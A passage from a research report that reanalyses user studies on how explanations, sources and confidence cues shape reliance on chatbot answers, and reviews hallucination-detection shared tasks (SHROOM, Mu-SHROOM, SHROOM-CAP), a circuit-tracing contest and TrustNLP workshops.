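Whether the trade is worth making depends on what the mistakes cost. Let c be the harm of accepting a wrong answer divided by the harm of rejecting a right one. The indicator is worth having if 8c is greater than 12, so if c is greater than 1.5. More generally, if r is the share of answers that are right, the condition is

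c > (r × fall in acceptance of right answers) / ((1 − r) × fall in acceptance of wrong answers)

If acceptance fell by the same amounts but the model were right 95% of the time, c would have to exceed about 7 for the indicator to be worth having. If the model were right half the time, a c of 0.4 would be enough. An indicator that was worth having on an old model may therefore not be worth having on a better one, unless its false alarms also become rarer.

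For a drug dose, c is probably far above 7, since a wrong dose can injure someone and a doubtful reader can ask a pharmacist. For film trivia, it may be below 1.5. The design of the display also affects c, because rejecting an answer often means checking it. A user who doubts a right answer loses a few seconds if the display quotes a source next to the doubtful detail, but may otherwise spend ten minutes searching or give up on the answer.

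### Explanations that persuade

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured both acceptance rates for several kinds of explanation. The physics, chemistry and mathematics problems came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves.

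The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. Everyone saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

The last column of the table is a calculation of how many correct decisions people would make if the acceptance rates stayed the same but the model were right 80% of the time.

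| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions if 80% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.5% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 69.2% |
| Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 62.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 67.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 64.8% |

Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers. People who saw a chain of thought accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought also persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

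The paper also measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest (47.3%) for people who saw no explanation, 43.9% for those who saw the one-sided argument, and lowest (40.9%) for those who saw both sides. The one-sided argument reduced false trust even though people who saw it accepted more wrong answers, because they also accepted many more right ones. A study that reports only false trust, or only how many wrong answers people accepted, can therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful.

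The differences for wrong answers are also small. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The 4-point rise with the one-sided argument and the 7-point fall with arguments for and against are both smaller than that. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger test. It would also suit some systems better than others, since for a system that is right 80% of the time, showing the chain of thought would lead to more correct decisions than showing both sides.

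The participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. In 83% of cases, they found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument afterwards, so the argument could not describe how R1 reached its answer. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful.

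### Sources and contradictions

Participants in that experiment could not look anything up, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave people links to open in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their preregistered experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether a response included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

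The last two columns again apply the acceptance rates to a model that is right half the time, as Theta was, and to one that is right 80% of the time.

| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions, half right | Correct decisions, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
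| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

People who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept those that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates.

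Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People also rated how well the explained responses justified their answers. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so people could not tell a good justification from a bad one.

Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. Acceptance of right answers rose by 6 points, which was not significant, but the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Even with sources, people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Since people chose whether to click, some of this difference may come from more careful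 participants clicking more.

All of the links were real and relevant. Li and Aral found that people trust broken and invented references as much as correct ones, which suggests that bad links would add the same credibility without the benefit. Even the good links showed a hint of this. Among people who saw a wrong answer, those given sources were more confident in their own final answer (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 without sources), although most of them still got it wrong.

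Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil put its share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave the two populations as about 213 million and 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. That seems worth trying, but only three questions had contradictions, and the researchers did not add or remove them, so differences between the questions may explain part of the effect. These explanations also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer. A reader who saw a contradiction between two invented dates would know something was wrong but could not work out the right date from them.

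### Doubt without a better answer

Readers might judge answers better if they could see how uncertain the model was. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers can already tell. They used token probabilities to measure the confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, then showed people only the answer and its explanation and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right.

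They compared the two in two ways. For the expected calibration error, they sorted the answers into M groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |average confidence in group m − share right in group m|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. They also calculated the AUC, here for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both are necessary. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its questions correctly, so a reader who gave every answer a 55% chance would have no calibration error, but an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

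The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' confidence and between 0.59 and 0.60 for the readers'. Readers were also badly calibrated. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was about 0.29 whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The models are old, and newer ones may write explanations that reveal more of their uncertainty.

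In a further experiment, readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the longer explanations didn't help them judge which answers were right. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance.

Readers' estimates improved on both measures when an answer's wording matched the model's confidence. The researchers simulated this by assigning wordings at random and then selecting the cases where the wording matched, so no group used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence.

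More importantly, participants' better estimates did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate in the selected cases. They gave the model's answer in 82% of all their responses. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

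This partly reflects the task, which required an answer to every question, whereas someone writing a bibliography can leave out a doubtful title or ask a librarian. But it still suggests that a warning needs to come with a way to act on it. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave people one, and those who used the links made better decisions.

### What people report after seeing fabrications

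Experiments with prepared answers can't show how people adjust their trust after months of ordinary use. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser and colleagues asked about this in an online survey on ChatGPT. They surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Five had never used a language model, and the researchers asked them only why they hadn't.

Among the rest, 68% said they had come across fabrications themselves. When asked how fabrications had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one. The researchers conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation rather than becoming suspicious of everything. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported only 70–80% trust when the answer had to be correct. Others still used ChatGPT but checked it more, or went back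 to Google for facts.

The comments support this conclusion better than the percentages do. Half of the users reported losing some trust, and only 11% explicitly described adapting their trust to the situation.

Adjusting trust to the consequences of an error is sensible, but it differs from calibrated trust as Lee and See define it, because an unimportant question doesn't make a model more accurate. The participant who reported 100% trust for unimportant questions was describing a willingness to accept errors with minor consequences, which is reliance based on a low value of c. A user with calibrated trust would expect more errors about an obscure composer than about Einstein, whatever the stakes.

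A survey of this kind also can't show whether people trust the right answers. Participants could report only the fabrications they had noticed, and 14% were unsure whether they had seen any. Someone who had believed invented details without noticing would truthfully report unchanged trust. The survey also showed participants an example of a fabrication, and one responded, "Damn, now I have even less trust," so some of the reported loss of trust probably came from the survey itself.

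People's reports of their own checking are no more reliable. In Ryser and colleagues' study, 38% of participants said they always check ChatGPT's answers, but some participants claimed to check everything and then admitted that they accepted summaries uncritically. The researchers recommend comparing such reports with chat logs and following people over time.

### A test for the catalogue message

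A company that wanted to test the message about the missing dissertation could combine the strengths of these studies:

1. Collect several hundred answers from the real chatbot and have people who can't see the detector's output check them. The detector then adds its messages, including its false alarms and misses.
2. Randomly assign users to see the answers with the messages, with no messages, or with the same number of messages placed on random answers. The random messages show how much of the effect comes from general suspicion.
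3. Give users a task in which the answers matter, such as preparing a bibliography, and let them search as they normally would. Pay them for correct entries and deduct more for a false entry than for a missing one, in line with the value of c for that task.
4. Continue for several weeks, and let users learn the truth about some answers later, as they might when a colleague fails to find a cited work.
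5. Record which answers users accept, which they check and how long it takes. Ask about trust as well, but treat the ratings as a secondary result.

The stakes and the setting affect what people do. Palod and colleagues paid for correct judgements, while Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same, which gave participants little reason to open a link. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT during a video call while thinking aloud. When links were available, they opened them about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Being watched probably made them more careful, so the company should record behaviour as unobtrusively as users' consent allows.

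The test also needs about 290 independent judgements of wrong answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 80% to 70%. In practice it needs more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If only a fifth of the chatbot's answers are wrong, the company can show wrong answers more often than normal and adjust the totals afterwards. But users who see many errors may become more suspicious, so one group should see the normal mix.

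With repeated use, people may learn from a warning or stop noticing it. The experiments by Palod, Kim and Steyvers and their colleagues each took a single sitting, so they can't show which happens. Users might check every flagged title in the first week. If a third of the warnings turn out to be false alarms, users may ignore most warnings by the fourth week, and acceptance of wrong answers would rise again. Users might also come to treat unflagged answers as verified, which would make them accept more of the fabrications that the detector misses. The company should report acceptance separately for flagged and unflagged answers each week.

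Researchers should ask users about trust before revealing which answers were right, because the effect of the indicators in Warren and colleagues' experiment disappeared once users had this information.

Finally, the company has to check whether any fall in trust is justified. It can ask users how many of the chatbot's next 100 answers they expect to be right and compare their estimates with its real accuracy. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and the messages lower the average estimate from 95 to 82, trust has fallen to about the right level. The company could then repeat the test with a version that is right 95% of the time. If the estimate again falls to 82, the messages are making users trust that version too little.

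## Coordinating the research through workshops, conferences and shared tasks

When a company tests its own warning message, the result is hard to compare with anyone else's. The experiments on reliance differed in their questions, models and pay. Detector research has the same problem. Liang and Wang, for instance, compared their network with a linear probe they trained themselves. One remedy is a shared task, in which teams run their methods on the same data and the organisers score them the same way. Another is a workshop, a small meeting on one theme, usually held alongside a large conference.

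### What a meeting can coordinate

Organisers can encourage work on particular topics by listing them in the call for papers, though researchers don't have to respond. TrustNLP's *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2025) invited work on explaining models' output and reducing hallucinations, as well as on privacy, bias and attacks, and its organisers hoped to connect these areas.

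Meetings also give researchers comments on early work. The organisers of TRUST-AI (2026), a European workshop on trustworthy AI, sent 30 short papers to three reviewers each and published 22. Fourteen of those needed major revisions, which at least two organisers or committee members then checked. Authors can present a paper at TrustNLP without publishing it in the proceedings, which leaves them free to publish it elsewhere. This can bring together groups that normally publish in different venues.

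A shared task coordinates research far more than a workshop or conference does, because its organisers choose the data, decide what counts as an error and set the scoring method. *MIB* (2025), which presents a benchmark for methods that trace computations inside models, calls a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field".

### How the first SHROOM contest worked

SemEval is a yearly series of shared tasks about meaning in language. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, describe its first contest on fabrication, called SHROOM (Shared-task on Hallucinations and Related Observable Overgeneration Mistakes). It ran as follows:

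1. **Produce the text.** The organisers had models translate into English, paraphrase sentences and define words from an example of their use. They selected fluent outputs, and they set one paraphrasing model to write longer sentences than the originals to provoke additions.
2. **Label it.** Five paid annotators judged whether each of 4,000 outputs contained only information that a reference text supported. The majority decided the label.
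3. **Release part of it.** Teams got 1,000 labelled items to develop their systems, plus 30,000 unlabelled ones for each of two tracks. The other 3,000 labelled items formed the test.
4. **Collect predictions.** For each test item, a team submitted a label and a probability. In the "model-aware" track, teams could also use the model that had written the text. In the "model-agnostic" track, they couldn't.
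5. **Score them.** The organisers ranked teams by accuracy and hid all scores until the contest closed.

The contest therefore tested whether a reference supported a text, which is a narrower question than whether the text was false. The annotators often disagreed even about that, splitting three to two on 29–32% of the items. One disagreement was over the word "cigarette", which some annotators apparently took to cover anything people smoke and others only tobacco.

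Forty-two teams took part, and 27 of them wrote papers about their systems. For the baseline, the organisers asked a small open model, Mistral-7B, whether the reference supported the sentence.

| Accuracy | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not a hallucination" | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| Baseline | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| Best team | 84.7% | 81.3% |

Mickus and colleagues observe that a system could reach the top scores by getting every clear item right and guessing on the disputed ones. With 30% of items disputed, this would give a score of 85% (70% + 15%). They don't show that the best systems behaved this way, which would require separate scores for clear and disputed items. The figure is still useful as a rough ceiling, because if people in general are evenly divided over an item, the majority among five annotators is close to a coin toss, and no detector can predict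 it.

When people disagree about whether a phrase is fabricated, highlighting it will seem wrong to many readers, however good the detector is. Obeso and colleagues had one model label each entity, so their data can't show how many of its labels people would dispute.

To make use of the annotators' disagreement, the organisers also gave each system a "calibration" score, the rank correlation between its probabilities and the share of annotators who had called each item a hallucination. The best team without access to the model scored 0.77 out of a possible 1. The measure compares only the order of the items, so a system whose probabilities are all half as large as they should be can still score 1. A company that wants to print a percentage next to an answer would need a test of the probabilities themselves.

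### What the winners did

The leading teams mostly fine-tuned a model on labelled examples or combined the verdicts of several models. Many of them used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but so did a team that came 30th in one track. Almost half of the teams that described their systems used DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, or a variant of it. One team came second in the model-agnostic track without using any OpenAI models.

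Access to the model that wrote the text helped little. The 38 teams that entered both tracks ranked similarly in each (rank correlation 0.884). This is only weak evidence against probes, which depend on such access, because few teams tried to examine the models. The contest mainly shows that teams can do well without looking inside the model. The models were also small and specialised, unlike the chatbots for which Obeso and colleagues built their probes.

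Teams that submitted more predictions tended to rank higher. Mickus and colleagues point out that luck could explain some of this, because each team could submit up to 50 times and its best result counted. If the test items were split evenly between the tracks, each score would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The second- and third-placed teams in the model-agnostic track were half a point apart, too close to rank reliably.

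### Marking the exact words

The 2024 contest left open whether its results held for large chatbots, languages other than English and errors inside a sentence. The organisers addressed all three questions the following year with Mu-SHROOM, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). Teams had to mark fabricated passages in the output of general-purpose models in 14 languages. Forty-three teams submitted 2,618 sets of predictions.

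The annotators marked individual characters, and the main score compared their marks with the system's:

IoU = characters that both marked / characters that either marked

The name stands for "intersection over union". Suppose the annotators mark "2002" in ChatGPT's answer about Kalai's dissertation, and a system marks "in 2002". They share four characters out of seven, so the score is 0.57. If the system instead marked a whole sentence of 100 characters, it would score 0.04. The measure rightly gives a low score to a display that shades everything, but it also lowers the score by nearly half for two letters and a space that no reader would mind. A second score compared the system's probability for each character with the share of annotators who had marked it.

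One of the most successful systems copied the way the annotators had worked. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one language model pick out suspicious passages and three others vote on each. They came first in Arabic and Basque, second in German, Swedish and Finnish, and third in Czech, Farsi and French. A team from Central China Normal University also simulated a group of annotators by giving several models different roles. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that supplying these models with relevant knowledge, both from their own training and from outside, helped.

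A system can win by imitating annotators, because the score measures agreement with them, but imitation is a less reliable way to find fabrications. If most annotators overlook a false date, a system that catches it loses points. Users still need the display to show them that date, since an ordinary reader would probably miss it too.

### Scientific text and smaller languages

The third contest, SHROOM-CAP, took place at CHOMPS, a new workshop on fabrication held in Mumbai in December 2025. Vázquez, Mickus and Tiedemann, who had also organised the first SHROOM, were among the editors of the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Confabulation, Hallucinations and Overgeneration* (2025). Teams judged whether answers about scientific publications contained factual mistakes and, separately, whether they were fluent. The contest covered five languages with plenty of training text, such as English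 and Hindi, and four with much less: Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu.

Systems performed differently in the two groups of languages, and the organisers conclude that detection remains an open problem, particularly where training text is scarce. One team merged five datasets into 124,821 examples, 172 times as many as in the original SHROOM training data, and came second in Gujarati with an F1 score of 0.51 (misses and false alarms both lower this score). Random guessing would score about 0.5 if half the answers contained errors.

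The same team ranked between fourth and sixth in the other eight languages. It concludes that careful data collection can outperform better architectures, which is hard to reconcile with those ranks. Another team, SmurfCat, tried several kinds of detector and found that language models trained as judges worked best, and that measures of uncertainty also helped.

Only five teams entered SHROOM-CAP, compared with more than 40 in each of the SemEval contests, but they submitted 1,571 sets of predictions, or about 35 per team for each language. With so few teams and so many attempts, the results are better evidence of how hard the data is than of which method is best.

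### A contest for tracing methods

The SHROOM contests rewarded teams for finding errors and didn't require them to explain those errors. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models, ran a contest closer to the tracing methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The contest used the MIB benchmark and had two tracks, one for finding the features that represent a given concept and one for finding circuits.

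A circuit is a part of the model that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. It resembles an attribution graph, but its nodes are usually whole attention heads and MLPs. In one test, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The scoring works like this:

1. A team ranks the connections in the model by importance.
2. The organisers keep the top 0.1% of them, then 0.2%, and so on in nine steps up to 50%.
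3. They give the rest of the model the activations it would have had on an altered sentence with a different answer.
4. They measure m, how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to the altered one, and calculate the circuit's faithfulness.

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. The organisers then summarise faithfulness across all nine circuit sizes with two scores. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, so circuits that perform well score higher. CMD is the gap between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Arad and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining behaviour, including unwanted behaviour, so it is the better score for tracing a fabrication.

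Four teams entered ten methods in total, eight of them for circuits. One team averaged the importance scores from four existing methods. Another resampled the data to find connections whose effect kept changing direction, and removed those connections. The table gives CPR for the three tests that these two teams both entered.

| Test | Best earlier method | Averaging methods | Removing unstable connections |
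|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 2.30 | 2.43 | 1.89 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.04 |

The team that used averaging entered only three of the eleven tests, but beat the best earlier method in all three. The other team entered nine and beat the best earlier method in three. There was little room to improve on CMD, where the best earlier method already scored 0.01 on the Qwen-2.5 names test, compared with 0.72 for a random circuit. A method that traces whole paths through the model scored 0.57 on the same test, so the organisers are too generous in saying that all submissions performed especially well.

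None of MIB's tests involves fabrication. MIB also includes only models that get at least 75% of a test right, so the circuits explain how models succeed. Adding a test for fabrication seems feasible. The format needs pairs of inputs with different outcomes, which are available from the work on known and unknown names. For example, "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" could be paired with the same question about Michael Batkin. Teams would then look for the circuit that determines whether the model answers or declines.

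### What single groups had not produced

The shared tasks have given the field resources it would probably otherwise lack. SHROOM's organisers published 20,000 individual judgements, which let anyone study disputed cases. Mu-SHROOM extended such labels to 14 languages, whereas most of the field's detectors and probes have been tested in English. The BlackboxNLP contest keeps part of its test data private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. The shared tasks also provided several groups' techniques in a form that one team could combine, which the averaging method required.

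Contests also reveal failures that researchers rarely publish. The Central China Normal University team describes several unsuccessful attempts. Path tracing's weak result on Qwen-2.5 appears in the same table as its good result on GPT-2 (a score of 0.02), whereas a group that chose its own tests could have reported only the GPT-2 result.

It is harder to tell whether the contests influence later research. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) cites both MIB and the averaging team's paper, which suggests that people working on circuits at least know the results.

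### Six years of TrustNLP

Workshops without a shared task produce fewer measurable results, but one of them, TrustNLP, has reviewed its own papers. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classifies all 144 papers in the workshop's proceedings from 2021 to 2026. Over that period, the workshop grew from 8 papers to 41. The table adds each topic's share of the year's papers, calculated from the study's yearly totals.

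| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 8 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 38 | 41 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 14 (37%) | 13 (32%) |
| Explainability | 5 (63%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (7%) | 3 (14%) | 2 (5%) | 13 (32%) |

"Truthfulness" covers hallucination, factual accuracy and confidence. "Explainability" covers explanations of output and studies of a model's internals. The 2026 count for explainability is uncertain, since the text of the paper also gives it as 11. Gupta and colleagues attribute the return of explainability to new methods such as probes, sparse autoencoders and steering. Its share of the programme is still well below its starting level.

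One of the researchers labelled every paper from its title and abstract, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, independently did the same. All three agreed completely on 60% of the papers, and the researcher decided the rest after seeing the models' suggestions. For truthfulness, the researcher's agreement with the two models was 0.65 and 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to show a rise from 0 to 13, but too low to make much of the difference between 14 and 13.

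Most of the authors have also organised the workshop or edited its proceedings, so they have an interest in presenting it as important. They take its growth as a sign of sustained investment by the community, but they don't compare it with language research as a whole, which also grew quickly over these years. They do report some unflattering findings, though, concluding that the workshop still has no framework connecting its topics and that each new capability tends to start another separate line of research.

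### Do workshops steer the field?

Gupta and colleagues find that the topics of TrustNLP papers follow events, which suggests that the workshop does not steer research. It had no papers on truthfulness until 2023, the first edition after ChatGPT's release, although translation and summarisation researchers had been studying hallucination for years. Later shifts in topic followed the arrival of open-weight models and AI agents.

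This pattern is easy to find after the fact. The workshop has one edition a year and major releases come every few months, so any change of topic will follow some release. The "stable" delay that the paper describes may just be the time between submission deadlines. But the finding about truthfulness doesn't depend on matching topics to releases, and it suggests that the workshop came to the subject late.

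The researchers also compared TrustNLP with four main conferences on language processing. They searched the titles of conference papers for about 30 words, such as "hallucination" and "fairness", and had Claude sort the 2,169 matching papers by topic. The workshop's mix of topics was close to the conferences' average. This could be because the workshop reflects its field or because the conferences quickly imitate the workshop. Researchers could test this by checking whether a topic's share at the workshop predicts its share at the conferences the following year better than its share at the conferences predicts its share at the next year's workshop.

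The 2025 call for papers is a more direct test of whether organisers can connect topics. The published labels put 14 papers from that year under truthfulness and 2 under explainability, but none under both. Across all six years, five papers have both labels, four of them from 2026. In one of those four, Bugaud found, much as Akarlar did, that changing activations often breaks a correct answer and seldom repairs a wrong one.

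Researchers have begun to combine the two subjects, a year after the call for such work. The simplest explanation is that tools such as sparse autoencoders had become widely available, since interest in them grew far beyond this workshop. Workshops seem to reflect the field more than they direct it. Shared tasks more plausibly direct it, because 40 teams will work on whatever problem the organisers set, at least for a few weeks.

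### Who meets at the workshops

Explaining fabrications to users requires people who study models and people who study users, so a useful venue would attract both. Several meetings in 2025 and 2026 had suitable aims. Goldblum, Narayanam and colleagues organised *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, to connect basic research with the practical problems of using language models. The programme had five invited talks, a panel and dozens of posters. Most posters were about attacks, privacy, bias or the inner workings of models, and no poster title refers to a test of explanations on users.

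Two ICLR workshops followed in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. One, *Agentic AI in the Wild*, was about fabrication in AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel. Its organisers named human-computer interaction and cognitive science among the fields they wanted to bring together, but the announced themes of all six invited talks were hallucination in agents and how to make agents reliable.

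ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* workshop took place a day later and listed "human-AI trust calibration" among its topics. Fernanda Viégas of Harvard gave a keynote on making interpretability useful to users, which was the closest match to this report's subject at any of these meetings. The workshop accepted 20 papers for talks and 124 for posters. Several examine whether models explain themselves faithfully, and one uses probes to predict from the question alone whether an answer will be right. Again, no title mentions an experiment on how users respond to explanations.

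EnCORE, a research institute, held a three-day workshop on interpretability at the University of California, San Diego, in February 2026. Its aims included effective human oversight. Only one of the 26 keynotes and invited talks was explicitly about people. In it, Emanuel Moss of Intel discussed the social side of trustworthy AI in factories.

TRUST-AI, held in Bremen in August 2026, was the most human-centred of the five. It covered business, law and ethics as well as technology, and participants did group work on using general-purpose AI in office jobs. Even so, explainability and hallucination detection were in separate sessions, the first grouped with fairness and bias and the second with confidence.

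User tests were clearly not a main theme at the three meetings whose paper titles are public in full, although a technical paper can include a small user study without mentioning it in the title. TrustNLP's 2026 edition has one promising title, "Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right". None of Gupta and colleagues' six categories of trustworthiness is for users' trust, so a paper about whether people accept the right answers would have to go under another heading.

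The meetings mostly connect people who already work on similar problems. Lily Weng organised both the EnCORE workshop and *Principled Design*, and Yan Liu gave keynotes at both. Hamed Hassani spoke at both ICLR workshops in Rio. Kai-Wei Chang, who co-wrote the TrustNLP retrospective, gave a keynote at EnCORE. A good idea about displays could spread quickly through this network, but someone who tests displays on users would have to bring it in.

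### A shared task with users

A contest could give both groups a reason to work together. Teams would receive the same chatbot answers, some right and some wrong, and submit a display for each, which could be highlights, a message, a source or nothing. The organisers would show the displays to randomly assigned users and rank teams by the harm their users' decisions caused, with one stated penalty for accepting a wrong answer and another for rejecting a right one. A team with a better detector could still lose if its message confused users.

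The main obstacle is the number of users needed. The test of the catalogue message would need about 290 judgements of wrong answers from each group. Each display in the contest would need about 580 judgements, half of wrong answers and half of right ones. The organisers could first score the detectors automatically and test only the five best displays on people. Testing those five and a plain-text version for comparison would take about 3,500 judgements, or more if each person judges several answers. SHROOM's annotators made 20,000, though each probably took less time than deciding whether to rely on an answer and perhaps looking it up.
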